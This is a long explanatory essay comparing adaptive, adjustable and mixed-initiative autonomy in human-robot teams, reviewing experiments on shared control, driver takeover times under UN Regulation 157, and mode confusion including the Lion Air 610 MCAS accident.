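Coactive design extends the argument to robots that do take turns with people. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues call adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative "autonomy-centered" because both approaches concentrate on who should do a task and how independently. Bradshaw had previously worked on adjustable autonomy, including the distinction between permissions and capabilities.

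Their alternative starts from interdependence, the ways people and robots rely on each other throughout a task. They compare it to playing a duet, where a pianist may play the same notes as in a solo but has to listen and adjust to the other player constantly. This reliance can be unavoidable, as when a robot cannot open a door and someone has to do it, or optional, as when a robot can cross a room alone but may do better if someone warns it about a step.

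In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson and colleagues argue that levels of autonomy hide these relationships. One example is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer selects an action and gives the human time to veto it. The computer can do all the work itself, so it is fully autonomous in ability. In their version of the level, it also acts only at the human's request and with the human's approval, so it has no autonomy in the sense of freedom from control. The level's number hides this difference because it makes the machine look about half autonomous.

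They also doubt that the levels are in the right order. A program that only lists options ranks near the bottom, but if the person has no other way to learn the options, the program may influence the decision more than the person who picks from the list.

How autonomous a system is also depends on the size of the task. A car that can follow an empty road but cannot handle traffic is semi-autonomous if the task is city driving, and fully autonomous if the task is following empty roads. Sheridan and Verplank meant their scale for a single elementary decision, but later writers applied it to whole systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added four functions, which separate different kinds of work, but Johnson and colleagues object that these still leave out how one kind depends on another.

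These criticisms are a convincing case against describing a system with one number, but they do not affect the distinction between adaptive, adjustable and mixed-initiative systems, which does not depend on a ten-point scale.

Johnson and colleagues want designers to ask instead what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a later paper with the same main title, illustrates this with a robot built by Terrence Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not reliably judge whether it could drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent the operator a picture and asked. The operator had to observe the obstacle, predict that the robot would ask before going on, and direct the robot with a yes or no. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, like Friday under H(*T*)A. The robot steered throughout,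 but naming it as the holder of control would leave out the operator's part in the decision.

### Picking up the hose

Their main test was a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

Johnson and colleagues, working with the team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, tried to automate the grasping and lifting. They recorded the movements of a successful attempt as a script and had the robot repeat them. This often failed, because the robot could not always position its hand correctly and had no way to check its grip. The operator could have checked it, but the script left no opportunity to do so. The team changed the script twice:

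| Version | What the operator could do | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic playback | Start the script | Nobody checked the grip |
| Step by step, with a preview | Check each movement before it happened | After a failure, the operator had to abandon the script and record another |
| Editable steps | Check, change, repeat or skip any movement | Some scripts still failed, but the operator could recover |

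The team used an average of ten scripts per run over five runs of the hose task in the competition. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts about nine times per run to check progress and made about seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

The operator could also move the robot's arm more simply, by dragging a virtual copy of it on the screen, and gave 99 per cent of arm commands this way. The team had kept the option of moving each joint separately, and three of the five runs would have failed without that option.

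The team won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. The ranking is weak evidence for coactive design, because the teams also differed in their walking software, displays and operators' skill. The history of the script is better evidence, because the same team got better at the same task by giving the operator more to see and more ways to respond.

### Who can change the shares

Defenders of the question "who holds control?" can reply that many systems do trade control outright. When Auto GCAS pulls up an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious, the system alone is flying it. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending, in which one party has all the control. Even if trading is only an extreme form of blending, control still has a single holder in such cases.

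They can add that even in a blended system somebody set α. In the example of the two cups, a designer chose the 50 centimetres and the rule that the agent's share should equal its confidence, and the software applies that rule from moment to moment. If the person cannot change α, the system has adaptive autonomy. If the person sets α with a dial, it has adjustable autonomy, and if both the person and the software can change α, it is mixed-initiative. An earlier survey that Hagenow and colleagues cite uses a similar test to separate "shared control", where the human tunes the level of autonomy, from "shared autonomy", where the system adjusts it.

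Whether the person could have overridden the mixture is harder to settle. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a user can always get a stationary robot moving again, with two exceptions. In one, the agent opposes every command and the shares always cancel exactly. For example, if the agent pushes back twice as hard as the user and has a third of the control, the result is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}u + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2u) = 0$$

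In the other, the agent always has the whole share and its command is to stay still. Dragan and Srinivasa treat such cases as adversarial, but the car that could not merge behaves in much the same way because of a safety feature. The proof also guarantees only that the robot will move, as the robot at the pillar kept doing, not that it will go where the user wants.

The hose task shows a further limit to the reply. In the second version of the script, the operator could already stop it but still had no good way to correct the movement that was going wrong. The authority to intervene became more useful once the operator also had the means to do it well. Johnson and colleagues are right that designers still have much to do after deciding who may take control.

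The question "Who has control?" therefore remains meaningful if it is about a particular choice at a particular moment and allows the answer "both, in these proportions". At the pillar, the operator and the agent each supplied half of a command that neither would have given alone, which makes it harder to explain the collision and to decide who is responsible for it. It still makes sense to ask who could have changed the proportions, and whether that person could have seen the need in time.

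## Which arrangement performs better

Each arrangement has a known drawback. With adaptive autonomy, the agent may take over at the wrong moment; with adjustable autonomy, the supervisor may leave agents waiting; and with mixed-initiative autonomy, the two may compete for control. Few experiments have measured these drawbacks by having people do the same job under different arrangements, and most of those compared only two of the three. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) cites a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun, one of IMPACT's designers, in which studies of adaptive automation outnumber studies of automation that people adjust themselves by ten to one.

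### Two hundred searchers

Hardin and Goodrich compared all three arrangements in their simulated wilderness search. A supervisor had ten minutes and 200 robots to find five missing people. The robots started in the middle of the map. Ten items from a backpack lay around each missing person, and hundreds of unrelated objects lay across the area. Anything a robot detected went into a queue on the supervisor's screen, and the supervisor clicked to keep or reject it.

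Searchers could spread out 30 metres apart, which covers ground quickly, or comb a small area 6 metres apart, which misses less. The arrangements differed in who could start each kind of search:

| | Wide search | Close search | After finishing an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Searchers choose their own areas | Some searchers start one when the supervisor confirms a backpack item | Searchers choose a new area |
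| Adjustable | Supervisor assigns areas, or permits searchers to choose | Supervisor marks a small area around an item and sends searchers there | Searchers stop and wait, unless they have permission to choose |
| Mixed initiative | Searchers choose areas until the supervisor assigns one | Either side can start one | Searchers choose a new area |

A supervisor who dealt with each searcher separately would have had three seconds for each. Hardin and Goodrich discuss this limit as fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. Fan-out depends on how long a robot can work without attention and how long it takes to instruct. For example, if a robot works alone for 50 seconds after 10 seconds of instruction, it needs attention for 10 seconds in every 60, so one person can keep six such robots busy. Fan-out can be much higher if robots still do something useful after their instructions run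 out.

In the first experiment, 12 people ran four trials each, with either 200 or 400 unrelated objects on the map. The arrangements did not differ significantly in the two outcomes Hardin and Goodrich considered most important, how many people the teams found and their probability of success. Searchers travelled about 21 per cent further under adaptive autonomy and mixed initiative than under adjustable autonomy, but Hardin and Goodrich had ranked distance as unimportant.

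The extra objects kept supervisors busier. The average time to classify an item rose from 926 steps of simulated time to 1,726 under adjustable autonomy, and from 511 to 2,059 under mixed initiative. The search was hardly affected, because many searchers kept searching while items were waiting to be classified. With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the arrangements.

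### A harder search

For the second experiment, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers down and made them less likely to notice what they passed. A simple wide sweep would fail more often, so the supervisor's judgement would matter more. Eighteen people ran four trials each. Some had a map that marked five areas as likely to contain missing people, although one of the five was wrong.

| | Adaptive | Adjustable | Mixed initiative |
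|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Lowest | Second | About 57% |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |
| Share of the map covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time searchers spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Steps to classify an item | 163 | 923 | 550 |

Under adjustable autonomy, an average of 36 of the 200 searchers were standing still at any moment. Some supervisors were too busy to give new orders, some did not realise that a group had finished, and some had trouble finding the idle searchers on the screen. Under adaptive autonomy, supervisors classified items quickly because they had nothing else to do. They also classified the most items, but 400 of the 455 items on the map were distractions.

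Hardin and Goodrich concluded that mixed initiative was the best of the three arrangements. It came first on more measures than either of the others, including the two most important, though it tied with adjustable autonomy on one of these, the number of people found.

### How much of the result comes from the design

Mixed initiative was the sole leader on only one of the two most important measures, probability of success. Hardin and Goodrich calculated this by multiplying the chance that a missing person was in an area by the chance that a searcher passing through would notice them. The result is steadier than a count of people found, which can't exceed five, since a searcher may walk past someone through bad luck. But it leaves out the last step, in which the supervisor has to recognise the person in the queue.

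The measure also gives credit for going over promising ground again, which searchers under mixed initiative often did. On a wide sweep, a searcher had a 25 per cent chance of noticing something on each pass. After *n* passes, the chance that it has noticed is

$$1 - 0.75^n$$

which is 44 per cent after two passes and 58 per cent after three. Adaptive searchers covered more of the map, but a single pass over most of it would have missed three-quarters of what was there.

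This disadvantage came partly from the second experiment's new settings. In the first experiment, a wide sweep covered five cells of the map at each step, with a 50 per cent chance of noticing something in each, equivalent to searching 2.5 cells perfectly. In the second, it covered three cells at 25 per cent, equivalent to 0.75 cells, a drop of 70 per cent. The close search's effectiveness fell by only half, as its detection chance went from 90 to 45 per cent. Adaptive searchers relied most on the wide sweep, so the change hurt them most. Hardin and Goodrich acknowledge that the new settings no longer match search experts' models. Under the first experiment's settings, which did match, adaptive autonomy had done about as well as the others on the main outcomes.

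The researchers attribute the poor result for adaptive autonomy to the searchers choosing areas badly and lacking prior knowledge. The adaptive searchers could not use the shaded map, even when the supervisor had one. But the missing map can't explain much of the gap, because under mixed initiative, supervisors had a 56.9 per cent probability of success without the map and 57.5 per cent with it. Control over how many searchers to send after finding a backpack item probably mattered more. Under adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative, supervisors could send extra searchers to the spot, but under adaptive autonomy they had to accept however many the program sent.

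Under adaptive autonomy, the supervisor therefore lost control over where to search as well as the authority to switch, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two losses. A program that accepted the map or sent more searchers to each item might have narrowed the gap without letting the supervisor switch.

Searchers under adjustable autonomy were also idle partly because they were designed to stop by default after finishing an assigned area. With a standing policy such as "when you finish, choose the next area yourself", many of the 36 idle searchers would have kept moving, and only the supervisor could still have changed their level of autonomy.

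Judging by their statistics, Hardin and Goodrich also appear to have treated all 72 trials as independent, although each person ran four. This would make the differences look more certain than they were. The difference in probability of success is probably large enough to hold up under a stricter analysis, but the difference in people found is less likely to.

### When sharing authority should work

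Hardin and Goodrich give three conditions for mixed initiative to work with large teams. First, the person and the agents must be good at different things. In the study's simulation, supervisors concentrated on finding one missing person at a time while the remaining searchers kept covering ground elsewhere. Second, the agents must be able to make progress without waiting for the person. Third, the person must be able to see quickly what many agents are doing and redirect them.

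Even under these conditions, supervisors sometimes wasted the searchers' time. Under mixed initiative, they often overrode a searcher's choice, and they tended to send searchers on long journeys when others were free nearby. Hardin and Goodrich suspect these journeys cancelled out much of the benefit of having the map.

The conflict for control at the hazard sign suggests a fourth condition, that the agent must be able to tell what the person is trying to do. EMICS could not, and it kept interrupting the operator. If a supervisor and a robot disagree about where it should go, the disagreement holds up the whole job when there is only one robot, but in a team of 200 searchers the other 199 carry on.

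### When only one side can switch

Researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel compared adaptive and adjustable autonomy for a single robot in *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025). Participants guided the robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. In one condition, only the person could switch between steering and monitoring, and in the other, only the robot could. The researchers recorded completion time, collisions, time spent steering and results on the second task, and asked participants about their workload, trust and awareness.

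When the robot made the switches in control, the work was more efficient and people reported a lower workload. People felt more aware of the situation when they made the switches themselves, but this awareness was self-reported, and someone who has been deciding when to steer may feel better informed than they are.

In the Army experiment, Vogl and colleagues measured awareness more strictly, by freezing the exercise at unpredictable moments and asking the 24 aviators what was happening. The aviators understood the situation better when the software needed their consent, so the evidence for an advantage in awareness does not depend only on self-report.

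Some of the other advantages of consent look weaker. Consent did not reliably change the aviators' workload, and their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ. The evidence that they trusted the automation more appropriately came mainly from how long they looked at automated tasks, especially fuel management.

Which arrangement performs better also depends on how good the automation is. Vogl and colleagues set theirs to score about 80 per cent on most tasks, similar to or slightly better than a novice, so that handing it every task would not always be best. Aviators therefore had good reason to refuse some offers. If the software had outperformed them at everything, each refusal would have made the results worse.

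Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, found the opposite for awareness. Participants did several flight-related tasks at once, one of which could run automatically. In the first experiment, software switched that task between manual and automatic based on electrical signals from the participant's brain. In the second, participants switched it themselves. Participants in the first experiment were more aware of the instrument readings, had a lower workload and did better on a resource-management task.

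These were two separate experiments, so the participants may have differed in ways unrelated to the switching. The person's job was also different in the Army exercise, where Vogl and colleagues' software monitored an estimate of workload and lit a switch when it recommended a change, so the aviators only had to accept or ignore the suggestion. Bailey and colleagues' second group had to manage the allocation of the task themselves. Letting software detect when a change is needed and a person decide whether to make it may preserve awareness without adding much work, but none of these experiments compared prompted with unprompted switching.

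### A robot that sets its own pace

*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* describes a test with a physical robot. Twenty-seven people each assembled four gearboxes with a robot arm, which held the gears and placed the parts. For some, the arm moved at a fixed 65 per cent of its maximum speed. Others could choose 30, 65 or 100 per cent with buttons. For the rest, a camera tracked the worker's head and hands, and the arm moved at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away, slowed as they came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres.

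| | Fixed speed | Worker sets speed | Robot sets speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Average time per gearbox (seconds) | 446 | 381 | 320 |
| Rating of absorption in the work | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Rating of the task's demands | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The robot that set its own speed was the fastest, but speed was also what the researchers had varied. At a distance of *d* metres, between the two limits, it moved at this fraction of its maximum:

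$$\frac{d - 0.25}{0.75 - 0.25}$$

The robot's variable speed reaches 0.65 when the worker's head and hands are 57.5 centimetres away. Beyond that distance, the robot moved faster than the fixed-speed one, so a shorter time was almost guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair and that a faster fixed speed might have done better.

The workers' behaviour is more informative. Those with buttons changed the speed only about once on average. Most soon turned it up to the maximum, and after choosing a setting they mostly left it alone. They found the task slightly more demanding than the others did, but the difference shrank with practice. The group whose robot set its own speed had only six people, so the higher rating for absorption justifies a larger study but not a choice of design. The division of tasks never changed, so the experiment tested who should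 set the pace of the work, not who should do it.

### Pooling the experiments

Johnson's (2025) meta-analysis in *Teaming With Technology* combined 35 experiments, published between 2000 and 2025, that compared automation whose level could change with fixed automation or manual work. Changeable automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.5. If workload ratings follow a bell curve, a reduction of that size means the average person with changeable automation had a lower workload than about 69 per cent of people without it.

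Johnson included experiments regardless of whether the software or the user changed the level of autonomy, so the averages support variable autonomy in general but do not show who should control the switching. Johnson recorded who controlled it in each experiment but does not report a separate effect for each arrangement. The paper nevertheless recommends mixed initiative with a quick override for the person. It gives only approximate pooled results, and some of the workload studies it relies on are missing from its reference list, so its figures warrant caution.

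The trigger for the change also seems to matter. Johnson found the largest benefits when software responded to the operator's state, and the smallest and least consistent when it responded to poor performance. In an earlier comparison that Johnson describes, neither adaptive automation nor automation that people adjusted themselves clearly performed better. People who made the changes themselves were more confident and managed the system more actively, while those whose automation changed when their performance dropped reported more fatigue and anxiety. EMICS's trigger was also a drop in performance.

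### Practice and trust

In Chiou and colleagues' first simulation, mixed initiative had a 45-second advantage that may have come partly from practice. To investigate this, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, had twenty people each drive a simulated rescue robot through an arena and back five times. Ten had sole authority to switch, and the other ten shared it with EMICS. Everyone first had to complete a training course within a time limit and without a collision, which took 20 to 25 minutes.

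| | Operator-only switching | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (seconds) | 291 | 292 |
| Fifth trial (seconds) | 280 | 282 |
| Expert operator (seconds) | 273 | 272 |
| Changes of driver, first trial | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Changes of driver, fifth trial | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Practice made both groups about ten seconds faster, while the groups never differed by more than about two seconds. Participants were still slower than the expert after five trials, so they were probably still learning. Chiou and colleagues concluded that practice partly explained the earlier advantage of mixed initiative. They also expect mixed initiative to help more in harder tasks, or when an operator is too overloaded to switch.

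On a second task, comparing pairs of shapes, the mixed-initiative group gave 6.6 correct answers before driving and 8.5 during the fifth trial. The other group went from 9.0 to 9.4, not a significant improvement. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on EMICS and so had more attention for the shapes. But the mixed-initiative group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it still did not score higher than the other group in the fifth trial.

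After each trial of the same experiment, the operators rated their trust in the robot, their confidence in themselves, and how well they and the robot understood each other. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) reports that all three ratings rose significantly under mixed initiative. Mutual understanding, for example, went from 4.15 to 4.8 out of 5.

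The ratings also rose with operator-only switching, but not significantly. Confidence rose by 0.75 points in one group and 0.55 in the other, and average ratings over the five trials did not differ reliably. With ten people in each group, one increase can be statistically significant while a similar one is not, so the difference in significance does not show that trust grows faster under mixed initiative.

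Differences between individual operators may be more useful to designers. Under mixed initiative, operators who reported a better understanding with the robot made fewer switches and finished sooner. Training people to predict what the software will do might therefore improve performance, although operators may have felt that they understood it because they were doing well.

### Asking for help or setting a timer

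A designer can also divide the decision by letting the person choose a rule in advance for when the agent should step in. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 people who solved sliding-block puzzles online. A third of them worked alone, and a third could press a button for help. Before each puzzle, the rest chose how long they could go without acting before a program took over, and how many moves it would then make. Both groups with help could stop the program at any time.

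The timer uses the H(*T*)A strategy from the Electric Elves, except that the user sets *T*. Luo and colleagues describe it as a limited form of system initiative. It is closer to adjustable autonomy by Hardin and Goodrich's definitions, because the program applies a rule that only the user can set.

Each player started a puzzle with $3 and lost 1 cent a second, plus 5 cents for every move the program made. The hardest puzzle needed at least 55 moves, and leaving them all to the program would cost $2.75, plus at least 28 cents for the time taken. The player's money would run out just before the end, so people had to decide when help was worth paying for.

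The button and the timer produced similar results. People in both groups wasted fewer moves than those who worked alone, but did not get significantly further through the puzzles. The program stepped in after an average pause of 7.3 seconds with the timer and 4.7 seconds with the button. Despite the longer wait, timer users viewed the program more positively, including when they finished with little money left. People may like not having to decide whether to ask for help, even when this doesn't improve their performance.

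### Matching the arrangement to the work

Adaptive autonomy suits tasks where speed and low workload matter more than the person's understanding, provided the agent can measure the information its decisions depend on. The gearbox robot only had to measure its distance to the worker. Hardin and Goodrich's adaptive searchers covered almost the whole map, which would be ideal for finding something conspicuous that could be anywhere. They did badly when each pass missed most of the items present and finding one item was a reason to send more searchers to the same place.

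Adjustable autonomy is better if the person will need to understand the situation later, or if the automation makes mistakes that the person can recognise. It takes more of the person's effort as the number of agents grows, unless standing policies keep the agents working between instructions. With a single robot and a trained operator, adjustable autonomy was as fast as mixed initiative and caused no conflicts over control, so a designer needs a reason other than speed to let the software change the level of autonomy too.

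A large team is one such reason, because one person cannot attend to every agent and a disagreement with one of them does little harm. Another is the need for a backup if the operator faints, loses the radio link or leaves the desk. These experiments hardly tested the backup because their participants stayed awake and at their controls, so it could be far more useful than it appears from the average times.

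## Whether people can take control back in time

A driver whose car has been steering itself for half an hour may be reading a message when they need to take over. Any arrangement for returning control to a person relies on the assumption that the person can take it. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly in cars and aircraft.

### What a driver has to do

Under partial automation, the car steers and brakes but the driver must keep watching the road. Under conditional automation, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the takeover into stages. The driver notices the signal, works out what it means, chooses a response, returns hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes.

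If the lane markings disappear at roadworks while the driver is reading on a phone, the driver has to put the phone down, find out where the other cars are and how fast they are approaching, and decide whether to brake or change lanes. A hand on the wheel is a poor sign of how far the driver has got with this. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies with the situation. The paper therefore measures takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent.

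A driver supervising partial automation should already know what is happening on the road. But supervising a car is easier than driving it, and *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites research in which drivers with less to do paid less attention to driving and turned to other tasks.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 130 kilometres an hour to travel 98 metres. Averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where nobody needed to hurry, so part of the range reflects how quickly drivers chose to respond.

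The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes how much these averages differed, but individual drivers' times also vary. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and about one in 125 would need more than 10.

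Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the averages exclude drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, including those who have fallen asleep, and they decline to recommend a safe time limit from their data.

Nearly all the studies used simulators. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, drivers took an average of only 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that takeover times can differ substantially between real cars and simulators. The drivers may also have differed, since people testing a prototype are likely to be watching the road.

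The effect of a distracting task depends on what the task occupies:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with having the hands free | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert and having no task | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic, compared with an empty road | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds longer |

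The figures for closed eyes and for traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a device may delay drivers so much because they have to move it out of the way. In other work, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the alert.

Talking on the phone had less effect. In an experiment with young drivers, a phone conversation raised the average takeover time from 2.58 to 2.76 seconds in light traffic, while heavy traffic without a conversation raised it to 3.52 seconds. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), which used 753 simulated takeovers, also found that traffic mattered more than the distracting task. The reviews' findings on traffic conflict. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found shorter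 times in heavier traffic and suggests that traffic makes drivers more alert.

Warning drivers earlier helps, although they then take longer to respond. Earlier reviews cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found that each extra second of warning adds about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover. A driver with 10 seconds of warning instead of 5 would therefore take 1 to 1.5 seconds longer to act, leaving at least 3.5 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

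### Ten seconds and then a stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a car must return control to its driver. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The driver switches the system on and can override it. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over.

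| Time since the demand | What the car does if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off any film or game on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration or a similar physical signal |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
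| After stopping | Keeps its hazard lights on and does not move again without the driver |

The sequence resembles the Electric Elves' H(*T*)A strategy, except that the car keeps driving while it waits. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response, the system switches off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also override the system by steering firmly enough. In a severe failure, the car may begin to stop without waiting 10 seconds.

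At 130 kilometres an hour the car covers 36.1 metres a second. If it holds that speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at the normal limit, it needs

$$36.1 \times 10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 361 + 163 = 524 \text{ metres}$$

For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before getting there. In this example, it would have to make the request more than half a kilometre ahead, unless it slowed down while waiting.

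The car can't give 10 seconds' notice of a stationary lorry. At this speed the regulation requires the sensors to see at least 150 metres ahead, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds, and many drivers would have only just begun to act by then. The car therefore has to brake by itself, and at 5 metres per second squared it could stop in 130 metres. The 10 seconds are for handing over a journey that the car can still manage, so the regulation depends on a quick driver much less than it first appears to. The driver matters more after a severe failure, when the car may no longer be able to do everything the regulation normally requires.

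The car must also check that someone is available to take over. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, then issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. A driver who fell asleep could travel for about 55 seconds, or 2 kilometres, before the car began to stop.

These times come from the version of the regulation in force since January 2023. The UN has amended it several times, but the summaries of four later supplements in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* include no change to the handover times. GlobalAutoRegs lists a further supplement as under consideration.

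The experiments that Liang and colleagues compare recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds of warning, so research does not establish 10 seconds as the right limit. The recommendations differ partly because the experiments judged success differently. One found 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, while older drivers in another preferred 45 seconds over 15. Drivers may also mistake very early warnings for false alarms and ignore them.

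### Being wrong about what the automation is doing

A driver who hears a transition demand at least knows that they need to take back control. In mode confusion, a person is mistaken about what the automation is doing, so they may not realise that they need to take over.

The early Airbus A320 had a dial that set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A setting of 33 could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses only about 880 feet a minute, so a pilot who thought the dial was in angle mode when it was in rate mode would descend almost four times as fast as intended.

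Nadine Sarter and David Woods discussed such errors among airline pilots in their 1995 article *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* A simple machine changes mode only when the operator changes it, but cockpit automation can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. Pilots then have to keep track of changes they did not make, and the only sign may be a few letters on a display. Sarter and Woods found that this led to a different kind of error, in which pilots failed to step in because they had not noticed the change.

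In one simulator study, 20 experienced pilots had to abandon a takeoff while software was controlling the engine power. Many pulled the throttles back without disconnecting the software, which could have pushed the throttles forward again. Pilots knew how to use the automation in ordinary flight, and most of their difficulties came in unusual situations when they had little time to act.

### Lion Air Flight 610

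On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its final report a year later.

The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the pilots were flying by hand. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on this aircraft that sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

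After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The captain moved it back with a switch on the control column. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could start again, because the sensor reading was still wrong. He countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each movement, and the aircraft dived.

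The pilots could have stopped this with two cockpit switches that cut off electrical power to the stabiliser. The crew of the same aircraft's previous flight had used them when the same fault occurred, then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. That crew did not record in the aircraft's log that they had needed the switches, so the next crew did not know.

The KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor and incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. The accident is an extreme case of mode confusion because the crew had no reason to know about the software they were trying to take control back from. They had not misread a display or forgotten a mode, and several other alarms were sounding at the same time.

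The Lion Air captain and the automation kept undoing each other's work, as EMICS and the operator did at the hazard sign. But EMICS announced each change aloud, so its operators knew what was countering them. The captain could see and feel the stabiliser moving but was not told what was moving it.

### How two pilots hand over an aircraft

Pilots have a procedure for handing control to each other that leaves as little doubt as possible. The version in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airplane Flying Handbook* has three spoken steps and a visual check:

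| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The pilot who is flying tells the other to take the flight controls, and keeps flying | The second pilot not knowing that it is their turn |
| The second pilot takes hold and says "I have the flight controls" | The first pilot letting go before the second is ready |
| The first pilot confirms that the second has the controls | Either pilot being unsure whether the other heard the reply |
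| The first pilot looks to see that the second is holding the controls | A spoken handover that nobody has acted on |

If the reply never comes, the first pilot goes on flying. EMICS switched control without waiting for a reply, so it had only the first step. Regulation 157 is closer to the pilots' procedure, because taking hold of the wheel and looking at the road serves as the driver's reply, and the car then signals that the system is off.

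Such an exchange establishes who is flying but may leave out what the new pilot needs to know. According to the KNKT, the Lion Air captain did not tell the first officer how much he had been correcting the stabiliser. The first officer, who had been busy with a checklist, became the pilot flying without being prepared for what the aircraft would do next.

Losing control is a different failure from losing track of who has it. A driver who hears and understands the alarm but cannot steer in time has lost control, and an earlier warning might have prevented this. The extra seconds would not help a driver who has lost track and wrongly believes that the car is steering, because that driver would not use them. On a straight, empty road this mistake may cause no harm for a while, but once somebody needs to steer, it can lead to losing control because the time to take over has already passed.

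### What helps

Designers who want people to keep the power to intervene reply that much of the difficulty comes from poor equipment. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who received a request to take over responded 0.58 seconds sooner than those who had to notice the problem themselves. Adding sound or vibration to a visual request saved about 1.41 seconds, although few studies had tested this. In the review of 51 studies, alerts were associated with takeover times 64.7 per cent shorter, and displays projected into the driver's view of the road with times 14.8 per cent shorter.

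Practice and anticipation also help drivers take over faster. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, and 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparing drivers may help more than new alerts, and would forbid handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

Faster takeovers are not always safer. In the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate rise in crashes. Urgent situations probably cause both the fast responses and the crashes, so this does not show that slower drivers would have been safer. But it means that an alert can make drivers respond a second sooner without improving the takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that the quality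 of a takeover also depends on how much the driver is dealing with and how well they understand the situation.

Liang and colleagues would have the car predict how long this driver will need and then add a buffer:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

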